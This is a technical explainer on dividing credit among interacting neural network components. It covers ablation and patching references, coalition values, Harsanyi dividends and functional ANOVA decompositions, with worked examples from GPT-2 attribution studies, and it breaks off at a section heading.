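# Dividing credit among interacting neural network components: why there is no unique answer

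## What does it mean to give each component its share of an effect?

Component attribution assigns each internal part of a neural network a number for how much it contributes to something the network does. It is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. In language models, the parts usually belong to a transformer, the architecture that nearly all of these models use. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a shared running sum, called the residual stream, from which the network predicts the next word.

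Researchers want a number for each component's share because such numbers give a simple account of a behaviour, in which one head supplies most of it, another a little, and the other hundred nothing. This account is sound if each component's effect stays the same whatever the others are doing, but often it doesn't. One head may matter only while another is working, or only once another has failed, and then part of the effect comes from the two together. An experiment can measure the size of this joint part, but no experiment on the network can determine how much of it each head should get.

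### Components, removal and coalition values

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can switch off or replace on its own. The researcher chooses how finely to divide the network. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, point out that a transformer can be divided into attention blocks, single heads or even individual parameters. They divided an image-recognition transformer into 82,944 components, each a row of one of its weight matrices. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model and the test case for much of this research, has 144 attention heads.

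To remove a component, a researcher has to replace its output with some other value, called the reference, because later layers still need an input in its place. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the common options. Zero ablation writes zeros, mean ablation writes the component's average output over a dataset, and activation patching copies in the component's output on a different prompt. Patching is more selective than the other two. If the network reads "The Colosseum is in" and a researcher patches in activations from "The Louvre is in", the change concerns the landmark, whereas zeros also erase any information the component carried about the language or the kind of sentence. Shah and colleagues warn that ablation shifts activations away from their normal values rather than truly removing the component, and that an attribution score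 describes the result of that shift.

The behaviour must also be a single number. A language model gives every candidate next word a raw score, its logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. For the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a natural measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer, "Mary", minus the logit of the wrong one, "John". Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it to probability because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream. A component can therefore raise the logit difference by a fixed amount, but the resulting change in probability depends on where the probability started. If the two names start at even odds, a head that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of the right name from 50 to 88 percent. A second,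 identical head raises it only from 88 to 98 percent, even though it adds the same amount to the logit difference.

Once the components, a reference and a measure are chosen, an experimenter can record the coalition value v(S), which is the measured behaviour when only the components in the set S keep their real activations and the rest are set to the reference. Usually, the components in S still compute their activations from whatever input reaches them, so a later head's output can change when an earlier head is set to the reference. The term "coalition value" comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something together might divide it. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied the idea to image classifiers, where v(S) was, for example, the classifier's accuracy when every filter outside S was fixed at its average output. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026)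 uses the same construction inside a single attention head, with the head's three input channels (query, key and value) as the players. Channels in the coalition receive activations from a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and the others receive them from a corrupted prompt, an altered version that does not.

The total effect to explain is v(all) − v(none). An attribution assigns each component a number as its share of that total, and it is complete (game theorists say efficient) if the shares sum to the total. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods, most of which score the input features of a model, can each be described by three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour to measure, and how to summarise each feature's influence. The same choices describe methods for components. The first two determine the coalition values,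 and the third determines how credit is divided.

### When effects add up

Two summaries are appealing largely because they need very few runs of the network. The leave-one-out effect of component i is the change when only i is removed from the intact network, v(all) − v(all except i). The add-one-in effect is the change when only i is restored to a network where every other component is at the reference, v(i) − v(none). A researcher can also restore the components one at a time in some order and credit each with the change that follows. The same sequence in reverse removes the components one at a time.

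The behaviour is additive if every component i has a fixed weight w(i) such that, for every set S,

v(S) = v(none) + the sum of w(i) over all i in S.

Adding i to any set that lacks it then raises the value by w(i), because the other weights cancel. The leave-one-out effect is this increase when every other component is present, the add-one-in effect is the increase when none is, and each step of a removal order is the increase for some set in between. All of these equal w(i), and the weights sum to the total effect, so there is no need to choose a sharing rule.

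With three or more components, leave-one-out and add-one-in effects can agree even when the components' effects are not additive. Suppose the score is 0 with no heads, 2 with any one of three heads, 5 with any two, and 7 with all three. Each head has an add-one-in effect of 2 and a leave-one-out effect of 7 − 5 = 2, but these effects sum to 6, one less than the total. When the heads are restored one at a time, the missing unit appears at the second step, which adds 3 instead of 2.

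Large networks are not additive, but a sum of fixed weights can still predict their behavior well on average. Shah and colleagues ablated a random 5 or 10 percent of the components in three image classifiers, repeated this between 50,000 and 200,000 times, and fitted one weight per component by linear regression. Predictions from these weights correlated highly with the outcomes of new random ablations and were better than predictions from leave-one-out scores. The researchers still call the linear form misspecified and say it is unclear in advance why it should work. Random ablation is also a weak test of the linear form, because when 5 percent of components are ablated, any given pair is ablated together in only about one run in 400. A strong dependence between two particular components therefore hardly affects the fit.

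### Two heads that do not add up

Suppose a hypothetical network has two heads of interest, A and B. The logit difference is v(none) = 0 when neither head is active, v(A) = 6 when only A is active, v(B) = 5 when only B is active, and v(both) = 8 when both are active. The total effect is therefore 8.

| Way of scoring | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Add-one-in | 6 | 5 | 11 |
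| Restore A first, then B | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Restore B first, then A | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Leave-one-out falls 3 short of the total and add-one-in overshoots it by 3. Both errors have the same source. A raises the logit difference by 6 when B is absent and by 3 when B is present, while B's effect drops from 5 to 2 when A is present. The drop is the same for both heads because it is the same combination of values either way:

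v(both) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none) = 8 − 6 − 5 + 0 = −3.

The interaction of A and B is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. (For larger groups, the corresponding quantity is the Harsanyi dividend.) Here the interaction is −3, so the total is 6 + 5 − 3 = 8. Add-one-in scores leave out the interaction, so they sum to 11. Leave-one-out scores include the full −3 in each head's score, which counts it twice, so they sum to 5.

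Both restoration orders reach 8. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) explains that any order will, for any number of components, because each step starts from the value at which the previous one ended, so the intermediate values cancel. Every order therefore satisfies completeness, but completeness doesn't determine which head gets the −3. That depends entirely on which head is restored second.

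Such gaps occur in real models. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ran GPT-2 small on 1,000 John-and-Mary prompt pairs. When they restored the clean activation of one head, L9H9, in a run on the corrupted prompt (denoising), the logit difference rose by 2.575. When they replaced the head's activation in a run on the clean prompt (noising), it fell by only 0.294. The interaction between the head and the rest of the network is −2.281. L9H9 ranks as the most important head in the model under denoising but twelfth under noising.

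### AND and OR

Two extreme cases help in reading such numbers.

| Case | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(both) | Add-one-in (A, B) | Leave-one-out (A, B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0, 0 | 8, 8 | +8 |
| Running example | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 6, 5 | 3, 2 | −3 |
| OR | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8, 8 | 0, 0 | −8 |

In the AND case, neither head has any effect alone, so a researcher who only restores heads one at a time will miss both. In the OR case, either head is enough to produce the full effect, so a researcher who only removes heads one at a time will miss both. Restoring the heads in sequence doesn't divide the credit either, because the full effect of 8 appears with the second head in an AND and with the first in an OR. An even split of 4 and 4 is appealing because A and B are interchangeable in both cases, but adding or removing either head never has an effect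 of 4, whether or not the other is present.

AND structures arise where components depend on one another in series. Heimersheim and Nanda give the toy case of a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words, so neither word's signal is enough alone. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 36 pairs of heads in which one passes on information about a repeated name and the other depends on it. All 36 pairs interacted in the AND direction, some only weakly, with sizes from 0.004 to 0.503 on the logit-difference scale.

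*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the OR case with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. The bottle still breaks if either throw is taken away, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no effect for either. Two neurons can produce nearly the same pattern if either one alone pushes a later component close to its maximum. Mueller also cautioned that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated strict simultaneous redundancy of this kind in a large language model, where each of several causes of an effect usually makes a measurable difference.

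There is better evidence for backup, where a second component takes over when the first one fails. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads help write the correct name to the output, and researchers have documented eight backups for them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three heads lowers the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects; in an additive network, the ratio would be 1. Studies like this one measure losses from the intact network instead of gains from the empty one. This reverses the sign of a two-component interaction, so an OR-like pair, which is negative in the table above, is positive in these studies.

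### More values than scores

A set of n components has 2^n coalition values, because each component is either in or out. Two heads have 4, the three channels in *Circuit Fingerprints* have 8, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10^43. An attribution replaces these values with n numbers, and Il Idrissi and colleagues observe that choosing an attribution method is akin to choosing how to summarise. For an additive network the summary loses nothing, because the n weights and v(none) reproduce every value. Otherwise, a full description takes another 2^n − n − 1 numbers, one for each group of two or more components. That is 1 for two components, 4 for three, and 1,013 for ten.

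The shares are not uniquely determined even when every measurement is available. In the two-head example, the experimenter knows all four values exactly, but completeness gives only one equation, a + b = 8, for two unknowns. The pairs (6, 2), (3, 5), (4, 4) and even (10, −2) all satisfy it. Researchers have put much work into sampling methods because nobody can run 10^43 experiments, but that is a separate problem. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that there are many ways to partition a network's performance among its neurons. They add further conditions that single out the Shapley value, which averages a component's effect over all orders.

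### Bricks, mortar and genes

Biologists had already argued over how to divide credit among interacting causes. The geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006) attacked attempts to say how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from environment. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. It is equally absurd to ask what proportion of a plant's height is due to fertilizer and what proportion to water. Lewontin held that unless causes are fully independent, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes" of a single event. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) describes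 it as widely accepted that in single cases neither genes nor environment can be given particular credit.

The standard way around the problem was analysis of variance, which divides the variation in height across a population, rather than one plant's height, into an average effect of genotype, an average effect of environment and an interaction term. Lewontin objected that these averages depend on which genotypes and environments the population happens to contain. The average effects of the two heads also depend on the cases included. If B is present in a fraction q of cases, the average effect of A is 6 − 3q, which is 6 when B is never present, 4.5 when it is present half the time and 3 when it is always present. Someone therefore has to choose q. *Diversity and its causes*, a review of Lewontin's work, lists the candidates in the genetic case: a uniform distribution, one that suits the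 researcher's interests, or the one that history produced. Under additivity the choice does not matter, because the effect of A is the same at every q. In a later paper, Northcott extended the critique and called analysis of variance ill-suited to measuring the relative strength of causes.

Lewontin's argument only partly carries over to networks. The volumes of mortar and bricks measure what each man put into the wall, while the effects of two heads are both changes in the result, the logit difference, so comparing them is at least meaningful. Lewontin also wanted biologists to study the norm of reaction, a table that gives the resulting trait for every combination of genotype and environment. He noted that nobody can compile one for complex human traits, since the same genotype cannot grow up in many environments. A network researcher can run the same network on the same prompt with any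 set of heads at the reference, and can therefore compile the whole table for a handful of heads. The table shows that the interaction of A and B is −3, but it doesn't determine how to divide the −3 between them.

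## How is a joint effect separated from individual effects?

For two heads, one subtraction isolated the joint effect, −3. Three components require more subtractions, because they form three pairs and each pair may have its own joint effect. Game theorists use a method that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1963. It assigns each group of components an amount, called the Harsanyi dividend, that belongs to that group and not to any smaller group within it.

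### Harsanyi dividends

The calculation starts from the smallest sets. The dividend of the empty set is v(none). After that, the dividend d(S) of a set S is what remains of its coalition value after subtracting the dividends of all smaller sets inside it:

d(S) = v(S) − the sum of d(T) over every T inside S except S itself.

For the two heads this gives d(none) = 0, d(A) = 6, d(B) = 5 and d(AB) = 8 − 0 − 6 − 5 = −3. Now suppose that in a three-component game the behaviour has the value 6 when A and B are active without C, and 0 otherwise, including when all three are active.

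| | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dividend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |

A and B together produce an effect of 6, and adding C cancels this effect. C has no effect alone or with just one of the others, so its influence appears only in the dividend for all three components.

The same numbers come from a direct formula, without working up from the small sets. Writing |S| for the number of components in S,

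d(S) = the sum of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T) over every T inside S, including S itself.

For a pair, this is the formula v(both) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none) used earlier. For a trio, it is the value of all three components together, minus the values of the three pairs, plus the values of the three single components, minus the value of the empty set, which here gives 0 − 6 = −6. The two methods agree because each v(T) is the sum of all dividends inside T. If we substitute those sums into the formula, the dividend of a smaller set R appears once for every T between R and S, with alternating signs. When S has k more components than R, the coefficients of R's dividend add up to (1 − 1)^k, which is zero, so only d(S) remains.

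Once v is fixed, the dividends are unique. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) explains this using unanimity games, in which a group earns 1 if all its members are present and 0 otherwise. With n components there are 2^n − 1 such games, and none is a weighted sum of the others. Any set of coalition values with v(none) = 0 can therefore be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, and the weights are the dividends. The three-component game is 6 times the unanimity game of AB minus 6 times that of ABC.

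The dividends depend on where the counting starts. If a researcher counts losses from the intact network instead of gains from the empty one, the three-component game has different dividends: −6 for C, +6 for AC, +6 for BC and −6 for ABC. A and B now have no joint term. Both lists are correct, but they use different backgrounds, and the interaction of A and B is 6 when C is absent and 0 when C is present. Gevaert and Saeys give the general rule that the interaction of a group, with certain other components present, is the group's own dividend plus the dividends of all larger groups formed by adding some of those components. For A and B with C present, this gives 6 + (−6) = 0.

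The same arithmetic works for the words in a prompt. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a language model that rates film reviews from −1 to 1. The model gave "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" a score of 0.81, against 0.54 with the words removed. On its own, "but" lowered the score, so a test of single words would have wrongly classed it as negative. Its pair scores with "bad" and with "enjoyable" were strongly positive, though they also include part of the larger groups' dividends.

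### Activations with many possible values

Coalition values give each component two states, real or reference. But an activation varies continuously from prompt to prompt, and one may want to decompose the behaviour over its whole range. For two activations x1 and x2, the aim is to write

f(x1, x2) = constant + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2),

where f1 and f2 are the main effects and f12 is the interaction. This equation alone doesn't determine the terms. We can add any function of x1 to f1, subtract it from f12, and get the same f. The expression x1 + x2 + x1·x2 appears to have two main effects and an interaction, yet it equals (x1 + 1)(x2 + 1) − 1, which appears to have only an interaction.

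Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, propose to count as interaction only the variation that terms with fewer variables cannot represent. Their algorithm, purification, works on functions that can be written as tables. It moves the average of each row of the interaction table into the row variable's main effect, then does the same for the columns. The predictions stay the same because every amount subtracted from one term is added to another.

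The two heads make a small example. Suppose all four states are equally common and the whole function starts out in the interaction table.

| Step | A absent, B absent | A absent, B present | A present, B absent | A present, B present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| After moving the averages for A (2.5 and 7) | −2.5 | +2.5 | −1 | +1 |
| After moving the averages for B (−1.75 and +1.75) | −0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 | −0.75 |

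The main effect of A is 2.5 when A is inactive and 7 when it is active. Moving the average of these values, 4.75, into the constant leaves −2.25 or +2.25. Once all the averages have been moved, the terms with both heads active add up to 4.75 + 2.25 + 1.75 − 0.75 = 8.

For more variables, the algorithm starts with the largest groups and moves their averages into the smaller ones. One pass is enough when the states are equally common. Otherwise, correcting the columns can disturb the rows, so the algorithm repeats. Lengerich and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining imbalance that halves with each iteration.

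After purification, AND and OR have the same main effects and an interaction of size 0.25. Each interaction has one sign when the inputs match and the opposite sign when they differ. Lengerich and colleagues call the two interactions identical, but for any given inputs their signs are opposite, as they were for the AND and OR heads.

### Contradictions in fitted models

The freedom to move effects between terms matters in practice because the way a fitted model divides them depends on the training procedure. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, on California house prices from the 1990 census. Before purification, the interaction term for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artefact, which the researchers traced to the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco.

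They also trained models to imitate COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Many of the main effects that boosted trees learned directly had the opposite sign to those in other models and in purified ones. In models of intensive-care mortality, purification changed the risk curve for blood urea nitrogen, a common blood test, even in a model class designed to fit main effects before interactions. Purification did not change any of the models' predictions.

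An earlier study of random forests, another kind of tree model, had the same problem. It simulated genetic data under labels such as "interaction only", "redundant" and "synergistic", and concluded that the forests were poor at learning interactions. After purification, the interaction has the same size, 0.25, in every scenario that contains one, while the main effects differ by up to a factor of three. Lengerich and colleagues argue that the results instead show that forests find interactions more readily when the variables involved have strong main effects.

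Even after purification, the size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure the output. The product x1·x2 contains an interaction, but its logarithm, log x1 + log x2, does not. Likewise, the two identical heads that each added 2 to the logit difference do not interact on that scale, but on the probability scale their interaction is 98 − 88 − 88 + 50 = −28 percentage points.

### Functional ANOVA and the anchored decomposition

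The terms that purification arrives at form the functional ANOVA. As Owen (2018), in *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives*, recounts, Wassily Hoeffding and Ilya Sobol' introduced it independently, Hoeffding in 1948 and Sobol' in 1969. It applies the analysis of variance that Lewontin criticised to a known function instead of a population. The constant is the average of f over all variables. Each further term is the average of f with the variables in S held at their actual values, minus all smaller terms:

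f_S = average of f given the variables in S − the sum of f_T over every T inside S except S itself.

This is the dividend recursion again, with averages of f in place of coalition values.

When the variables are independent, every term except the constant averages to zero over any one of its own variables. This condition makes the terms unique. Averaging f over all the variables removes every term but the constant, so the constant is the mean of f. Averaging over every variable except x1 leaves the constant plus f1, which determines f1. The terms for larger groups of variables are determined in the same way.

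The condition also makes the terms orthogonal, so the product of any two different terms averages to zero. *On the separability of multivariate functions* (Goda, 2018) shows this by noting that at least one variable appears in one term but not the other, and averaging over that variable first makes the product zero. The variance of f is therefore the sum of the variances of its terms. In the two-head example, the total variance is 8.69, of which A's main effect accounts for 58 percent, B's for 35 and the interaction for 6. A sizeable joint effect can have a small share of the variance, since the same interaction takes 3 off a total that would otherwise be 11.

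The anchored decomposition replaces averaging with substitution. The researcher picks a fixed point c, the anchor, and removes a variable by setting it to its value in c. The constant is f(c), the main effect of x1 is the change when only x1 moves from its anchor to its actual value, and the interaction of x1 and x2 is

f(x1, x2) − f(x1, c2) − f(c1, x2) + f(c1, c2).

Here a term is zero whenever any of its variables equals its anchor value, which again makes the terms unique. With the reference as the anchor, the terms are the Harsanyi dividends of a patching experiment. For the two heads, these are 6 and 5 individually and −3 jointly. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this correspondence holds in general. At any given input, the functional ANOVA terms are also Harsanyi dividends, but the coalition values average over the missing variables instead of fixing them.

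### One formula for both

In 2010, Frances Kuo and colleagues showed that both decompositions are cases of one formula. Let P_j be a rule that turns any function into one that doesn't depend on the variable x_j. The rule must leave a function unchanged if it never depended on x_j, and removing several variables must give the same result in any order. Mathematicians call such rules commuting projections. For the anchored decomposition, P_j sets x_j to its anchor. For the functional ANOVA with independent variables, P_j averages over x_j.

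Each rule splits f into P_j f, the part that remains without x_j, and (I − P_j) f, the part that removal takes away, where I is the operation that leaves a function unchanged. Making this split for both of two variables gives four terms:

f = P1 P2 f + (I − P1) P2 f + P1 (I − P2) f + (I − P1)(I − P2) f.

With two variables, the four terms are the constant, the two main effects and the interaction. Goda states that, for any number of variables, the term for a group S is found by applying (I − P_j) for every variable j in S and P_j for every variable j outside it.

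*Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms* (2024) points out that the resulting decomposition has a minimisation property. Part of this property follows directly from the formula. If f is a sum of pieces and no piece contains both x1 and x2, then applying (I − P1)(I − P2) turns every piece into zero. So as long as the removal rules satisfy the three conditions, no choice of anchor or distribution can create an interaction in an additive function.

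Gevaert and Saeys go further and show that every valid additive decomposition comes from some rule for removing groups of variables. To choose a decomposition is therefore to choose what it means for a variable to be absent. XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise, shows how much this choice can change. At the input (1, 1), where the output is 0, the terms are:

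| Decomposition | Constant | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored at (0, 0) | 0 | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Functional ANOVA, all inputs equally common | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Both rows sum to 0. From (0, 0), switching on either input raises the output to 1, so each has a main effect, and the interaction has to cancel both. When we average over the other input, the output is 0.5 whether x1 is 0 or 1, so neither input has a main effect. Both decompositions detect an interaction, but they disagree about whether the inputs do anything individually. (The reference has a similar influence on component scores.)

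### When variables depend on one another

Uniqueness and orthogonality in the classical ANOVA depend on the variables being independent. Activations in a network are not independent, because they all derive from the same prompt and later heads take the outputs of earlier heads as input. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) note in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* that when variables are dependent, the usual formula, which averages f given the variables in S, no longer isolates pure interactions.

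This failure occurs even for an additive function such as f = x1 + x2, when both variables follow a normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Given x1, the expected value of x2 is 0.9 × x1, so the formula gives x1 a main effect of 1.9 × x1 and, by the same reasoning, gives x2 a main effect of 1.9 × x2. It must then add an "interaction" of −0.9 × (x1 + x2) to make the effects sum to f. Fumagalli and colleagues derive this kind of spurious interaction for any linear function of two correlated variables. In a simulation with four inputs and correlations of 0.9, they found that an input the function did not use received as large an individual effect as the three it did use.

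Researchers can avoid this by treating the variables as independent anyway. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, explain that the ANOVA formulas remain valid if the averages use an artificial distribution in which each variable varies independently of the others. The anchored decomposition doesn't need a distribution. Both calculations, however, use combinations of values that may never occur together. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, give the example of a patient whose systolic blood pressure is lower than their diastolic pressure. Few if any such cases appear in a model's training data, so its output for them is a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

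Giles Hooker's generalised functional ANOVA, published in 2007, keeps the real distribution and changes the condition on the terms. Each term must be orthogonal to every function of a smaller group of its own variables, so an interaction cannot contain anything that a main effect could represent. Terms for groups that do not contain one another, such as f1 and f2, may still be correlated. For x1 + x2, Hooker's condition correctly gives the main effects x1 and x2 and no interaction. But the variances of the main effects, 1 each, no longer add up to the total variance of 3.8. The remaining 1.8 comes from the covariance between them.

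Hooker's conditions determine the terms only implicitly, as the solution to an optimisation problem. Two papers from 2026 construct the terms explicitly. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) builds them from simple sign patterns divided by the probability of each combination. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* does the same for continuous inputs, with polynomials in place of sign patterns. Finding the decomposition then means estimating a list of coefficients, although the researchers have not yet analysed how accurate the estimates are with limited data.

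Their tests also suggest that the importance of joint terms varies greatly between tasks. On six standard tabular datasets, main effects and pairwise effects together reproduced at least 85 percent of the variance in the models' outputs. For a model that classifies poker hands, main effects alone reproduced 0.3 percent, which makes sense because whether a hand is a pair or a flush depends on how the cards combine.

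These constructions don't cover every kind of dependence. The categorical version is unique only if every combination of categories has some chance of occurring, and the continuous version requires a probability density that stays above some positive minimum throughout a box of possible values. Without such conditions, several splits can fit the same data. For example, if heads A and B are always active together or inactive together, the data contain only the values 0 and 8, and a main effect of either head can account for the difference. If they are never active together, the data contain 0, 6 and 5, and two main effects fit these perfectly with no interaction. Ferrere and colleagues attribute this ambiguity to the data, not to their method.

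Network activations probably violate both conditions, since earlier activations can completely determine a later one. Patching avoids the problem by creating the missing states. Its drawback, which Mase and colleagues describe, is that some patched runs may put the network in a state that no prompt would produce.

### The joint term has no owner

None of these methods divides the joint term among its members. The formula for the dividend of AB treats the two heads alike, so swapping their labels leaves the −3 unchanged. The functional ANOVA attributes as much as possible to the main effects, but −0.75 still belongs to the pair. In the three-component game, the dividend is −6 whether we attribute all of it to C for cancelling what A and B produce, or to A and B for producing only what C cancels.

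Gevaert and Saeys therefore treat the decomposition and the weights that turn it into scores as separate choices. Fumagalli and colleagues show that common scores differ only in those weights. The Shapley value, for instance, assigns half of the joint effect of −3 to each head, so A gets 4.5, midway between its add-one-in score of 6 and its leave-one-out score of 3.

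## How much do the scores depend on what replaces a removed component?

The interaction of −3 between heads A and B holds only for one particular reference. If something else replaced the heads' outputs, the same heads could have a different interaction on the same prompt, or none. A product of two numbers illustrates why.

### One product, three references

The function f(x, y) = xy has the value 6 at the input (3, 2). We remove a variable by setting it to its reference value, as in the anchored decomposition. The last column of the table shows each variable's main effect plus half of the interaction.

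| Reference | v(none) | v(x) | v(y) | v(both) | Main effects (x, y) | Interaction | Equal split (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0, 0 | 6 | 3, 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2, 1 | 2 | 3, 2 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0, 6 | 0 | 0, 6 |

The function and the input are the same in every row, and only the starting values differ. Starting from (0, 0), changing either variable alone has no effect because the other is still zero, so all 6 units come from the interaction. Starting from (1, 1), the interaction shrinks to 2. Starting from (3, 0), x already has its actual value, so y accounts for the whole change and the interaction is zero.

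For any reference (a, b),

xy − ab = b(x − a) + a(y − b) + (x − a)(y − b).

The first two terms are the main effects, each equal to the change in one variable times the reference value of the other. The last term is the interaction, which is the product of the two changes and is negative when the variables move in opposite directions. For example, if x falls by 2 and y rises by 1 from (5, 1), the interaction is −2.

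Averaging the interactions measured from several references is also different from measuring the interaction from their average. Suppose a dataset contains the inputs (0, 0) and (2, 2) equally often. Using their average, (1, 1), as the reference gives an interaction of 2. Using (0, 0) gives 6 and using (2, 2) gives 0, for an average of 3. The extra unit arises because x and y rise and fall together in the data. For the same reason, the interaction between two heads can depend on whether a researcher replaces their outputs with averages or with outputs from randomly drawn prompts.

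### References for network components

Researchers commonly use five kinds of reference for components.

| Reference | Question | How it can create an unnatural state |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | What if the component wrote nothing? | Later layers lose a constant signal that they normally receive |
| Mean output over a dataset | What does the component's response to this prompt add to its usual output? | The mean may be a value the component never produces |
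| Output on a random prompt (resampling) | How much does it matter that the component responded to this prompt and not another? | The random prompt may conflict with what other components carry |
| Output on a chosen, altered prompt (counterfactual patching) | How much of the difference between two prompts passes through this component? | One run mixes information from two prompts |
| Learned constant (optimal ablation) | How well could the network do without this component's information? | The best constant may lie outside the component's normal range |

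*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between using zeros and using the mean by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Replacing the output with zeros removes both parts, while replacing it with the mean removes only the deviation. For the John-and-Mary task, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, advise using zeros if the explanation should include whatever makes the model expect a name at all, and means if it should take that expectation for granted and cover only the choice of name.

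The choice of replacement matters even when the network's algorithm is known. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a program instead of trained, that outputs the proportion of x's in a text so far. One of its connections is used only for information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. Resampling preserves this information and makes the connection seem unnecessary, while replacing the connection's value with zeros destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential. Earlier researchers had treated the answer from zeros as correct and concluded that three automated search methods made mistakes. But those methods used resampling or approximated it, and all three could match the resampling answer perfectly.

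Patching in an activation from a prompt with the opposite answer removes information and also pushes the model toward the wrong answer. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference on the original prompt, subtracts 3 when the names are swapped, and adds 0 on average. Replacing its output with the mean lowers the logit difference by 3, but patching in its output from the swapped prompt lowers it by 6, because that output supports the wrong name.

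Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt, while spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which may suggest a different prompt or conflict with the information other components carry. To minimize spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. To find such constants, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from a component's mean output and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model's prediction loss stops improving.

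### States the network never enters

Replacing a component's output with zeros is risky because all components share the residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb later ones that matter. In its experiments, the reduced model had to keep more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

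Replacement activations taken from real prompts can also produce combinations that don't occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Copying the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. With enough patches, this happens for every shape except a box aligned with the axes, where any value of one neuron can occur with any value of the other.

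Such departures are harmless if they don't affect later layers, but they are a problem if they activate a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, because an intervention can then produce the expected answer by a route the network never uses. To find out how to detect this, Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) planted inactive pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They ran 1.4 million interventions, including ordinary patches, and switched the pathways off to see which successes had relied on them.

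Distance from natural activations was a poor warning sign. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures did worse than chance at identifying successes that relied on a planted pathway. Liu and Chen had more success with a test that restricts later neurons to their natural ranges and checks whether the answer stays the same. By this test, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models depended on neurons outside those ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent on one task, using a method that searches for an effective direction after the researchers exclude the most natural ones.

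These results are reassuring about simple patches in the smaller models, although the test can miss unusual combinations of individually normal values. They are less reassuring about optimised replacements, because optimisation often found the planted pathways. Liu and Chen did not test learned constants, but these may carry a similar risk, since they are optimised only for their effect on the output.

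### Comparisons in language models

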